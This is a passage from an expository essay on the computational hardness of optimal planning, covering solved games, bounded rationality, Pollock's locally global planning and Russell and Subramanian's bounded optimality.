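To rule out good approximations too, Lusena and colleagues repeat the game *m*² times, with a new hidden clause each time, and reward the agent only if it succeeds in every round. With the four clauses above, there are 16 rounds and the best value drops to (3/4)¹⁶, or about 0.01. If a formula's four clauses can all be true together, its best value is still 1. Suppose a fast algorithm always found a policy with at least a tenth of the best value. The policy's value would be at least 0.1 for the satisfiable formula and at most about 0.01 for the one above, which would be enough to distinguish them. The gap is even wider for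 longer formulas, so the same argument shows that no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value, unless P = NP.

For policies that use only the latest observation, even finding one at least as good as the average policy in polynomial time would imply P = NP. Lusena and colleagues conclude that designers of general planning methods must choose between guaranteeing speed and guaranteeing quality.

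### Working out what the evidence implies

Calculating the probabilities can also be hard. Even if a plan is a fixed list of actions, deciding whether it is likely enough to succeed is PP-complete when the problem is described compactly. PP contains questions about whether more than half of a huge number of possibilities meet some condition, and it includes all of NP.

*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) shows that this affects very small decisions. Suppose an agent bets on whether the state of the world is A or B. A correct bet pays 2 and a wrong one pays 1. The agent receives a signal and knows exactly what process produced it, but has no table of how likely each signal is in each state. Liu's proof uses a process that contains a logical formula. For example, the probability of A after one signal could be 0.4 + 0.2*z*, where *z* is the fraction of all settings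 of the formula's variables that make it true. Betting on A is better if *z* is above ½. With 50 variables, a single setting can decide this, and it changes the probability of A by less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Liu proves that if P ≠ PP, a fast method for always choosing the best action exists only when one action is best in every state. This is true even with only two possible signals. Accepting a near-best action doesn't help if the guarantee must hold after every signal. In the betting example, always betting on A earns at least half of the best possible payoff, and if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee more.

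A good action is easier to compute if the agent only has to do well on average and the number of possible signals is limited. The agent can simulate the process many times, keep the runs that produced the signal it saw, and take the action that would have done best in those runs. It may choose a bad action after a rare signal, but rare signals have little effect on the average.

### Other agents

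The best action in a game depends on what the other players do. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If the game has two players and is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy also gives a player the best result they can guarantee against any opponent. A computer can find such a strategy in time polynomial in the size of the full game tree, if both players remember what they have seen and done.

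Other games are harder. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium. In the mid-2000s, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou, followed by Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, showed that finding one is PPAD-complete, even with two players. Solving a problem in PPAD is like walking through a building in which every room has one or two doors. If you start in a room with one door, your path must end in another such room, but you may have to pass through exponentially many rooms to reach it. A fast method for finding equilibria would give a fast method for solving every problem in PPAD.

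Finding an equilibrium may not settle what to do, either. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road are in equilibrium whether both keep left or both keep right. A driver who thinks the other will probably keep left should keep left too. Once an agent has probabilities for what the others will do, it can treat them as part of the environment, and it again faces a planning problem.

Teams that share a goal face a different difficulty if their members see different things and can't communicate. Suppose two robots are searching a building. What the first should do after hearing a noise depends on what the second will do, which depends on observations the first hasn't seen, so they have to choose their complete plans together. If each robot takes five actions, with two options each time and one of two observations between actions, it has 2³¹ possible plans, and there are 2⁶² pairs.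 In 2000 Daniel Bernstein, Shlomo Zilberstein and Neil Immerman showed that planning for such teams is NEXP-complete, even for two agents and a finite horizon. NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in exponential time. It includes all of EXP, so no planning method for such teams can be fast in every case.

### Worst cases and typical cases

All these results concern the hardest cases in infinite families of problems. Lusena and colleagues point out that for many planning problems, existing algorithms will be fast and close to optimal. Hardness results don't determine how long any single problem takes to solve, as the Swedish tour showed. Checkers on an *n* × *n* board becomes extremely hard as *n* grows, but people play it on a board of fixed size, and the only way to find out whether a computer can solve that game is to try.

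Researchers have solved some very large problems exactly or almost exactly.

| Problem | Size | Result | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ positions | Draw with perfect play | 2007 |
| Othello | About 10²⁸ positions | Draw with perfect play | 2023 |
| Heads-up limit hold'em poker | 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points | Strategy within 0.001 big blinds per game of perfect | 2015 |
| Shortest tour | 85,900 places | 142,382,641 units | 2006 |

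#### Checkers and Othello

In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues describe a computation that ran almost continuously from 1989. They calculated the result of all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces, beginning with one-piece positions and adding a piece at a time. They then searched forward from the start of the game until each line of play reached one of those positions. This was easier because players must capture when they can, which quickly reduces the number of pieces.

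The forward search also skipped most of the game's positions. To prove that a player can at least draw, the search must cover every reply by the opponent, but it needs only one good move in each of the player's own positions. Alpha-beta search uses this fact and, in the best case, reduces a search of *N* positions to about √*N*. The forward search for checkers took roughly 10¹⁴ steps.

Every move in Othello fills a square, so a game lasts at most 60 moves. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, started with the 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves, counting mirror images and rotations once. Takizawa used existing Othello software to estimate the value of each position, and the estimates were accurate enough to pick out 2,587 positions that, once solved, would settle the game. The proof required searching 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, or about one in every 6.6 billion possible. At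 the speed Takizawa reports, this would take a single 3 GHz processor core about 1,300 years. Much of the search covered positions where one side already seemed clearly ahead, because a proof has to include them.

Checkers and Othello are "weakly" solved, meaning that researchers have a strategy that gets the best guaranteed result from the starting position. Such a strategy may not make the best move in every position. Takizawa's Othello program never loses, but if its opponent blunders, it may only draw when it could have won.

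A strong solution covers every position that can arise, and so far only smaller games have one. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) presents a complete look-up table for Connect Four, which researchers had thought infeasible. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) solves a smaller version of the number puzzle 2048. This is planning with visible states, because new tiles appear at random but the player sees the whole board.

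#### Poker

Poker players can't see their opponent's cards, so the search methods used for checkers don't work. Bowling, Burch and colleagues, in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, studied a two-player version with fixed bet sizes. Their algorithm makes two strategies play each other repeatedly:

1. At every decision point, it calculates each action's regret, which is how much more the player would have won by taking that action.
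2. It adds this to the regret from earlier rounds and resets any negative total to zero.
3. In the next round, each strategy chooses actions in proportion to their total regret.

Because the game is zero-sum, the strategies' averages over many rounds approach a Nash equilibrium. Treating hands that differ only in their suits as the same reduced the number of decision points to 1.38 × 10¹³. The computation took 1,579 rounds and 900 years of processor time, spread over 68.5 days. The final strategy is ε-optimal, with a measured ε of 0.000986 big blinds (the unit of stakes) per game, which is the most it would lose on average to a perfect opponent. Bowling and colleagues calculate that someone who played against it for 12 hours a day for 70 years, at 200 games an hour, couldn't reliably distinguish it from a perfect strategy.

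#### Tours and satisfiability

The 85,900 places in the record tour are points on a computer chip. University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* lists it as the largest tour problem anyone has solved, and Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2008), in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, confirmed that no shorter tour exists. The method goes back to a 1954 solution for 49 American cities. It relies on linear programming, which finds the best values for a set of quantities that have to satisfy simple constraints:

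1. Give each possible leg of the tour a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the tour uses it, and require the legs at each place to add up to 2.
2. Find the numbers that give the shortest total length. No tour can be shorter than this, because every real tour also meets the requirements.
3. If the answer isn't a real tour, for example because it consists of two separate loops, add a requirement that rules it out but keeps every real tour.
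4. Repeat until the lower limit matches the best known tour, splitting the problem into cases if necessary.

This works well because the lower limit is usually very close to the length of the shortest tour. In *On the solution of traveling salesman problems* (1998), Applegate, Bixby and colleagues called it the only known tool for problems with more than several hundred cities.

Some larger tours are excellent, but nobody knows whether they are optimal. The best reported tour of about 1.9 million places around the world is 7.5 million kilometres long. According to the University of Waterloo's *Solving TSPs*, Yuichi Nagata found it in October 2025, and it is 44 metres shorter than a record from 2021.

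Satisfiability solvers also avoid checking most possibilities. In the four clauses from the hidden-clause game, if x is true, (not x or y) requires y to be true and (not x or not y) requires y to be false, so x can't be true. If x is false, the other two clauses conflict in the same way, so no setting satisfies all four. In larger formulas, a solver that finds a conflict records its cause as a new clause, which can rule out a vast number of other settings at once.

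Chip designers routinely use such programs on formulas with millions of variables. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to prove that if you colour every whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, there must be three numbers of the same colour that satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². The number of possible colourings has 2,356 digits. The proof took up 200 terabytes.

#### Chess

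Chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. It was still unsolved in December 2026, according to *Black is OK. White has a problem* in the Hindustan Times, though most games between top programs end in draws.

Complete tables of perfect play in chess exist only for positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions with eight, nearly a hundred times as many as with seven. Lichess' *Op1* describes a table that covers 1.3% of them but about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in real games. In each position it covers, a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither can promote unless a piece is captured first, which would leave a seven-piece position that the existing tables cover. These positions could therefore be calculated without the other eight-piece positions. *disk-based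 8-piece TB generator* describes a program that could in principle produce the full eight-piece tables on ordinary hardware, but its developer, syzygy, doesn't expect anyone to finish them before the end of 2030.

#### Easier planning problems

We can't tell from the solved problems how hard a typical decision is, partly because researchers chose problems that looked solvable. Each has structure that lets a proof skip most of the possibilities, and ordinary planning problems often have useful structure too. For example, if the office robot's only job is to deliver coffee, it can ignore the mail and the state of the laboratory. It only needs to track its location, whether someone wants coffee and whether it has any, which reduces the 400 states to 20. Boutilier and colleagues survey methods that find such simplifications automatically.

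Hidden states are less of a problem when each observation leaves only a few possibilities. Lusena and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko that one can approximate the best chance of reaching a goal to within a fixed margin if the number of states that can share an observation is limited.

Another approach is to limit the agent's memory. Asadi and colleagues studied whether an agent can get its probability of reaching a goal arbitrarily close to 1. This is undecidable in general, but NP-complete if the policy can use only a fixed amount of memory. NP-complete problems can still be very hard, but programs like satisfiability solvers can solve many of them.

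In the warm-up example, an agent that can't count the minutes can press start with 1% probability each minute. It succeeds about 98% of the time, and a smaller probability would do better. Some problems need very little memory for an optimal policy. McCallum's maze, a standard test problem, needs one bit. In others, the best policy with a small memory is worse than the best policy overall.

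## Why open environments may leave no optimal plan to compute

An open environment is one whose possible states, actions and outcomes nobody can fully list in advance. Choosing a career and exploring an unfamiliar planet are examples. Othello is not, because its rules determine every position, legal move and result. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that unpredictability alone doesn't make an environment open. The agent must also lack a complete model of its task, so that it has to work out for itself which observations and tools are relevant and what they do. Poker is unpredictable but not open, because the players know every card that could come next.

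An incomplete list may prevent the agent from finding the best action, or it may mean that no best action exists.

### Small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) introduces decision theory with an omelette. Five good eggs are in a bowl, and a sixth may be rotten. You can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. Three acts and two states of the egg give six outcomes. If you don't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, you can split each state in two. If a spoiled omelette would mean finding another breakfast, you can split the first act into several plans, such as "break it into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong".

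Taken to its limit, this method turns a whole life into a single choice of policy. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human ability. He thought that even a picnic was too complicated to plan this way, so he applied the theory to small worlds, simplified decisions that leave out most of life. He couldn't give a general rule for choosing small worlds and thought the choice might always take judgement and experience.

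Savage showed that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still give the wrong probabilities. In one of his examples, Jones may buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his money. The convertible's value depends on whether Jones gets a holiday somewhere warm, even though the small world includes it as a definite outcome. Suppose the holiday has a probability of ½, and the convertible is worth 3 with it and 1 without it. A raffle ticket that wins the car only if the holiday happens is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5, and one that wins it only if the holiday falls through is worth ½ × 1 = 0.5. Someone who treated the car as a prize of fixed value would infer that Jones thought the holiday three times as likely to happen as not. Savage thought people would rarely be misled like this, but he found no practical test for it that didn't rely on the larger world.

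Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that many economists have forgotten this restriction. On his reading of Savage, a person should first imagine every piece of information she might receive and adjust her opinions until they are consistent. She has probabilities that she can update mechanically only after she has done this. If something happens that she never considered, she may have to change the list of states itself.

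### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Being unaware of a possibility is different from thinking it unlikely. Suppose the courier, who gives the motorway a 0.8 chance of being clear and a 0.2 chance of a jam, learns that the river beside it sometimes floods. Ordinary updating can't handle this, because the courier had never given a flood any probability, not even zero.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities. If the courier gives a flood a probability of 0.1, the other two become 0.72 and 0.18, still in a ratio of four to one. But the rule doesn't determine what probability the courier should give the flood.

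Binmore suggests using the old probabilities as limits. If the courier had been counting floods as jams, the probability of a flood lies between 0 and 0.2. The courier can then value a gamble on a flood by taking a weighted average of the two limits. Equal weights would again give 0.1, but the old evidence doesn't determine which weights to use.

People can also expect surprises without knowing what they will be. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to decision-makers who assign a utility to consequences they can't yet describe. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) uses a similar idea for agents that learn about causes and effects. Let *v*\* be the value an agent places on learning something unforeseeable, ξ(*a*) the weight it gives to this happening if it takes action *a*, and *E*(*a*) the action's expected value according to everything it has thought of. The action's value is then

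$$V(a) = \xi(a)\,v^* + (1-\xi(a))\,E(a)$$

Suppose a familiar route is worth 10 and can't surprise the agent. An unexplored route has an expected value of 8 and a weight of 0.2 on surprises, so it is worth 0.2*v*\* + 6.4. The agent should explore if *v*\* is above 18. The formula gives a best action for each value of *v*\*. Past surprises may help in choosing that value, but the agent has no list of possible discoveries from which to calculate it.

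A learning agent may eventually do well without such a list. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that sometimes reaches a state it didn't know existed. It gives the new state the average value of the states it already knows, then improves the estimate through experience. They proved a limit on the agent's total loss compared with the best policy for the real environment. In the long run, this limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, so with 100 times as many attempts, the limit on the average loss per attempt falls to about a tenth.

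The proof requires a finite number of states, a fixed set of actions, and an agent that returns to the same starting point after each attempt. A rover that falls into a chasm can't return to its starting point. Zhu and colleagues also assume a "homeland condition", under which undiscovered states are very probably worth no more than the average known one, but nobody can check this before exploring. The guarantee also concerns the best policy for the actual environment, which an agent can't work out from its current evidence if it doesn't know some of the states exist.

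### The frame problem

An agent may have all the information it needs and still miss an important consequence. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a robot called R1 whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. It has the information that the bomb is also on the wagon, but it hasn't inferred that the bomb will come along.

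Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot is designed to ignore irrelevant consequences. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of them to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

This is the frame problem in its broad sense, which is how to find what is relevant without checking everything. The term originally referred to a narrower problem in logic. A program that reasons from written facts needs to be told that painting a chair doesn't move it, that moving it doesn't change its colour, and so on. With 50 actions and 200 properties, it could need almost 10,000 such statements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, researchers have largely solved the narrower problem with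 logics that assume an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

That default doesn't specify where a robot should look for exceptions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard and updates the cup's location. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot that updates only the facts connected with its goal will miss this, and one that checks every fact may take too long. Which facts are relevant also depends on the task. It matters that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, and that the shelf is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard.

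People miss consequences too, so we shouldn't require a robot to catch every one. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this doesn't explain how an agent should decide what to leave out. His objection is fair, but it concerns how to find a good action. R1's information already implied that the bomb would come out with the battery, so a best action given that information could still exist. The frame problem makes a logically optimal output hard to compute, but when an agent is unaware of something, the evidence, options or utilities that define that output may be incomplete.

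The robots in these examples reason from stored sentences. Agents built on large language models can instead generate a course of action for a goal stated in ordinary language, as Foster describes, without a designer listing the possible situations. They can still misjudge what is relevant. The recurring failures Foster lists include hostile content redirecting an agent's behaviour.

### An office robot with no acceptable plan

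The philosopher John Pollock's *Against Optimality* argues that the usual definition of an optimal plan fails outside small, artificial problems. His example is an office robot that has to copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. Delivering to both would take extra effort and achieve nothing more. Pollock therefore counts two plans as competitors if carrying out both is worth less than carrying out at least one of them alone.

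Suppose a delivery is worth 10 and costs 2 to office 1 or 3 to office 2. Recharging the battery would add 4, and refilling the printer would add 3.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deliver to office 1 | 8 |
| Deliver to office 2 | 7 |
| Deliver to office 2 and recharge | 11 |
| Deliver to office 1 and recharge | 12 |
| Deliver to office 2, recharge and refill the printer | 14 |

Delivering to office 1 seems better than delivering to office 2. But delivering to office 2 and recharging is worth more than delivering to office 1, and it competes with it, because doing both plans would waste a delivery. Adding the recharge to the office 1 plan puts it ahead again, until someone adds the printer to the other plan. The general argument is:

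1. An agent whose knowledge and goals keep changing can't redo all its planning each time, so it has to adopt local plans, which are small plans for particular goals.
2. It is rational to adopt a plan only if no competitor has a higher expected value.
3. For almost any local plan, one can create a better competitor by taking an existing competitor and adding steps towards an unrelated goal.
4. Therefore it is almost never rational to adopt a local plan.

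Pollock considers this conclusion absurd and rejects premise 2. He also argues against banning plans that combine unrelated goals, which one might try as a way to reject premise 3 instead. In his example, a truck can safely carry one ton, and its owner wants to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Carrying both at once could break the springs, so the best plan is to make two trips. The ban would rule out this plan because it combines two separate goals.

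A better response is to compare the deliveries with the same extra tasks added to each. Office 1 is then always ahead by 1, provided that the extra tasks take the same effort after either delivery. As in the game of naming the highest number, we can rank two choices even if there is no best one. But tasks often affect one another. If the charging point is next to office 2, recharging may take less effort after a delivery there, and the ranking could reverse.

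### Comparing complete policies

If the office robot compares policies that cover the rest of its existence, premise 3 no longer applies, because none of those policies can be extended. With finitely many actions and observations and a finite lifetime, there are finitely many policies, so at least one is best. The robot's best action now is the first action that policy prescribes.

This reply succeeds as a point of logic. The office robot argument shows that expected value is a bad test for isolated local plans, but it doesn't show that the robot has no logically optimal output. Pollock grants that comparing complete policies by expected value seems plausible. He objects that no real agent could construct a complete policy, since even 300 yes-or-no features would give it about 10⁹⁰ situations to plan for.

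Another of Pollock's examples shows that the best plan can be easy to find even when the number of possible situations is huge. There are 300 blocks on a table, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block. You earn $100 if it succeeds. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy, and the arm removes a greasy block only 10% of the time. You have 300 chances to press a button, and between presses you can pay $1 to see which blocks are left.

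The first press of any button succeeds with probability 0.55, so it is worth 0.55 × $100 − $2 = $53. If that press fails, the block must be greasy, so pressing its button again is worth at most 0.1 × $100 − $2 = $8. The best plan is therefore to press each button once and never look, which earns an expected $15,900. Pollock reports that everyone he asked found this plan quickly, but none of the planning programs he had surveyed could. A complete policy would have to cover more than 10⁷⁴⁰ states of knowledge.

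The block puzzle is easy because its description includes every action, price and probability. Pollock's planetary rover lacks such a description. It may discover that sand of a certain colour is loose enough to trap its wheels, or it may see a sandstorm coming and need shelter. A complete policy would have to specify in advance what to do in both cases. The designers could simplify the rover's problem and compute the best policy for that, but a wider problem may have a different solution. For example, a delivery vehicle with a low battery may do best to recharge before its next delivery. But if the cheapest charging point is across town, where the vehicle has other jobs that will take all afternoon, it may be better to deliver first.

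### Whether a broad prior can supply the description

A rover's designers could follow AIXI's approach and give some probability to every computable environment. They can't list everything the rover might find, but they can list its motor commands and the possible values of each camera pixel. Powdery sand would then appear as a new pattern in the stream of pixel values, and some of the programs in the prior would predict it. Given suitable utilities for these streams, an optimal policy again exists.

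This also partly answers Binmore's objection that a prior based only on a list of states assumes the list will never need revising. A list of all programs needs revising only if no program can reproduce the environment, for example when the environment contains AIXI itself.

A broad prior therefore restores an optimum in many cases where nobody can list the situations, but someone would still have to define the goals. For example, they would have to translate "find out something important about this planet" into a utility for every possible stream of pixels before knowing what is on the planet. The optimum also depends on which universal machine defines the prior, and in general no program can compute that optimum.

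*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) raises a further difficulty for agents that are part of their environment. It represents the environment as a computation that can run any algorithm, and the agent as a finite piece of that computation. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell switches on or off according to its eight neighbours. The environment is larger than any such agent, so the agent may never have the capacity to store the best fixed policy.

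In their setting, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. This result depends on the goal, which they call interactivity. An agent scores highly if its future behaviour is complex but its past experience makes that behaviour predictable. This goal rewards continual adaptation, so the result doesn't apply to goals that can be met without learning, such as a thermostat's. In experiments by Lewandowski and colleagues, standard deep networks struggled to sustain this adaptation, while simpler linear networks did better as they got larger.

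### Locally global planning

Pollock's alternative is locally global planning. The agent keeps a master plan, which combines all the local plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. Thirty plans with ten instructions each make a master plan with only 300 instructions, and it can leave unforeseen situations open. The agent judges a possible change by how much it adds to the expected value of the whole. If *M* is the master plan and *M*Δ*C* is the same plan after change *C*, the marginal expected value is

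$$MEV(C, M) = EV(M\Delta C) - EV(M)$$

Making the change is rational if this number is positive. Suppose the office robot starts with no plans and first thinks of delivering to office 2. This adds 7, so the robot adopts it. Recharging adds 4, for a total of 11. The robot then notices that office 1 is closer. Adding a delivery to office 1 would lower the total, but replacing the office 2 delivery with it raises the total to 12. A change can also replace one plan with several, as when the truck's owner gives up the single trip and plans one trip for the gold and another for the silver.

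Under this method, the agent keeps looking for improvements, whereas a satisficing agent accepts any option that meets a fixed standard. In *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock says he is interested in what an agent should do given its actual cognitive limits, not in what an ideal agent should do. His theory therefore allows for a logically optimal output that the agent can't find.

Locally global planning doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever reach the best master plan, or even that there is one. If the office robot has to leave before it notices that office 1 is closer, it will rationally carry out the worse delivery. An agent that considers only one addition or deletion at a time might also never find the two-trip plan, because dropping the single trip makes things worse until both new trips are in place. The principle allows all three changes at once, but it provides no method for finding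 them.

Pollock only tentatively sketches how to build such a planner. He assumes that simple plans for valuable goals usually have positive value, and that the values of separate plans can usually be added together. He also assumes that the agent can detect the exceptions with a feasible amount of computation, and can often repair them without starting again. Detecting exceptions raises the frame problem again, since any part of the master plan might interfere with a new plan.

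The calculated improvements are also only as good as the agent's description of the world. R1's plan to pull out the wagon would have passed the test if R1 had included the value of saving the battery but left the bomb out of the calculation.

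## Bounded optimality, or the best program a given machine can run

Pollock's office robot has a rule for judging each change to its master plan, but its programmer must still decide how long it should search for changes and what kind of program should run the search. Russell and Subramanian argue that optimality should be a property of the program, because designers control the program, which then generates every action and computation.

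### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian arrive at bounded optimality through three older standards. The oldest is perfect rationality, which no agent can achieve outside trivial environments because choosing an action takes time.

Calculative rationality requires only that the agent eventually return the action that was best when it started deliberating. The chess program that searches every line to the end of the game meets this standard, but it loses on time because its search doesn't take the clock into account. AI researchers often built systems of this kind and then tried to speed them up. Russell and Subramanian suspect that such systems are a poor starting point for designing agents with limited computing power.

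Metalevel rationality requires an agent to find the best combination of computations and action for each decision, taking into account the time and other resources that the computations use. The statistician I. J. Good described this standard in 1971 and called it type II rationality. Suppose a chess program has a fixed time for each move. To meet Good's standard, it has to examine whichever positions will lead it to the best move that any search could reach in that time. But picking those positions also takes computation, and can be harder than the original problem of choosing a move. A search that examined only the winning line would be very quick, but the program would have to find the winning line before it could choose that search.

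Bounded optimality applies to the program as a whole, instead of to each action or computation.

| Standard | What has to be optimal | What it requires in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Each action, at the moment it is due | The best move, always on time |
| Calculative rationality | Each action, however late | The best move, even after losing on time |
| Metalevel rationality | The computations behind each action | The best possible search for each position |
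| Bounded optimality | The program | The best average results of any program the computer can run |

### The definition

The first and last of these standards have similar formulas. A perfectly rational agent has the agent function

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{f} V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

and a bounded-optimal agent has the program

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

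Here *M* is the machine, 𝓛_M is the set of programs it can run, and *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) is the value of the agent function that program *l* produces on *M*, averaged over the possible environments **E**. The first formula ranges over all agent functions, while the second ranges only over the feasible ones, meaning those that some program produces on *M*.

An agent function can be easy to compute but not feasible on a given machine. Suppose a machine can read 1,000 digits a second, and 10,000 digits arrive at once. One agent function requires the machine to show, one second later, whether their sum is odd or even. The arithmetic is simple, but the answer can depend on every digit, and a program can read only a tenth of them in one second, so no program for this machine produces that function. A function that requires the same answer after 15 seconds is feasible.

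The second formula, unlike the game of naming the highest number, always has a solution, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. Russell and Subramanian's example is a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory, or 2²⁶ bits. It can hold any of 2 to the power 2²⁶ programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of these programs can't play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected results under tournament rules, though Russell and Subramanian don't identify it.

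In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) recalls looking for a definition of intelligence that was certain to have a solution. He adds that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, because nothing can answer the question of what to do when you can't calculate what to do. His argument doesn't require a claim this strong. The courier had no time to process ten thousand sensor readings, so "take the optimal route" would have been useless advice, but the optimal route was still well defined.

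### Three procedures and an unknown deadline

Russell and Subramanian work out the bounded-optimal program for a simple agent. The agent has a set of decision procedures, each with a fixed running time and a quality, which is the expected utility of the action it recommends. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When the deadline arrives, the agent takes the action recommended by the best procedure it has completed. If it has completed none, it gets zero utility.

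Their example has three procedures, which we can call Quick, Medium and Slow. Quick has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, Medium has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and Slow has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

If the agent knows the deadline, it should run the best procedure that finishes in time. With 6 seconds, it should run Medium. If there is no deadline but each second of running time carries a fixed penalty, it should run the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the total penalty. In this example, every procedure gains 0.1 in quality per second of running time, so Slow is best if the penalty is less than 0.1 per second. If the penalty is larger, no procedure is worth running.

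Suppose the deadline is unknown but equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, and a signal announces it when it comes. A procedure that takes 7 seconds then has a 0.3 probability of finishing in time.

| Program | Finishing times | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Quick alone | 2 s | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| Medium alone | 5 s | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Slow alone | 7 s | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |
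| Quick, Medium, Slow | 2 s, 7 s, never | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25 |

Slow gives the best recommendations, but it is not the best procedure to run. Running all three in sequence does no better than running Medium alone, because Slow would finish only after 14 seconds and running Quick first has no net benefit. Quick adds 0.1 by giving the agent something to act on between 2 and 7 seconds, but subtracts 0.1 by making Medium finish 2 seconds later. If Quick took only 1 second, Quick followed by Medium would be worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, and the sequence would beat any procedure run alone.

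The number of possible sequences grows rapidly with the number of procedures. Russell and Subramanian prove that there is always an optimal sequence that runs its procedures in increasing order of quality, but with 40 procedures, that still leaves 2⁴⁰ sequences, or about a trillion. They then give a method that fills in a table with the best value of any sequence that ends with a given procedure at a given time. Its running time is proportional to *n*²*L*, where *n* is the number of procedures and *L* is the sum of their running times. If the 40 procedures take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, this is about 1.3 million steps.

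### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tested this method on a simulated mail sorter. The machine scans each letter's postcode and sends the letter to a bin. If the next letter arrives before the machine has dealt with the current one, the two jam, so each arrival is a deadline. The machine scores 1 for a letter in the correct bin and 0 for a letter in the wrong bin. It can also reject a letter, which takes no time.

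The real sorter that inspired the simulation used a single neural network to read postcodes. The simulation had 40 networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that ran for *t* seconds read the postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9*t*), which is 59% after one second, 83% after two and 99% after five. The simulation compared the optimised sequence with the best single network and two rules of thumb. One rule picked the network whose running time equalled the average gap between letters, and the other picked a network that would finish in time for 90% of letters.

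Both the sequence and the best single network performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence earned about 7% more utility per second than the network on the same hardware. When letters came more slowly, the sequence's advantage came from rejecting fewer of them, because a quick network had usually produced an answer even if the next letter came early. The 90% rule did badly when letters came less than about 3 seconds apart. The other rule did as well as the best single network at gaps of up to 2 seconds, but far worse at gaps above 5 seconds.

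A second test kept the average gap between arrivals at 20 seconds but changed how much the gaps varied. As arrivals became more variable, the sequence's performance hardly changed, and its lead over the best single network grew. Russell and Subramanian suggest that agents in unpredictable environments should have several default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated.

The 7% depends on the assumed accuracy curve. The optimality proof covers only programs that run these networks one after another, so a program in which one network built on another's partial results might do better.

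### Asymptotic bounded optimality

The strict definition is sensitive to small details of the machine. A slightly faster processor could make a different program the best one. Computer scientists avoid a similar problem with running times by ignoring constant factors, and Russell and Subramanian do the same for agents. Let *kM* be a version of machine *M* that is *k* times faster, and let *V*\*(*l*, *M*, *n*) be the lowest value that program *l* gets on *M* in any environment of complexity *n*. A program *l* is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants *k* and *n*₀ such that

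$$V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n) \quad \text{for every program } l' \text{ and every } n > n_0$$

In sufficiently complex environments, the program matches any other program's worst-case results if it runs on a fast enough machine. For ordinary problems with one right answer, the algorithms that meet the definition are exactly those that are optimal in the usual sense, up to a constant factor.

With this looser standard, one program can be optimal for every pattern of deadlines. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. In the example with three procedures, it does nothing for the first limit, runs Quick for the second and third, and runs Slow for the fourth. On a machine four times faster, it completes Quick after 0.5 seconds and Slow after 2.75 seconds. It therefore does at least as well as any program on the original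 machine, whenever the deadline falls.

A fourfold speedup is always enough in this simple setting. If the deadline comes after *t* seconds, the first limit that is at least *t* is less than 2*t*, and the earlier limits add up to less than another 2*t*, so the machine needs to fit less than 4*t* seconds of work into *t* seconds.

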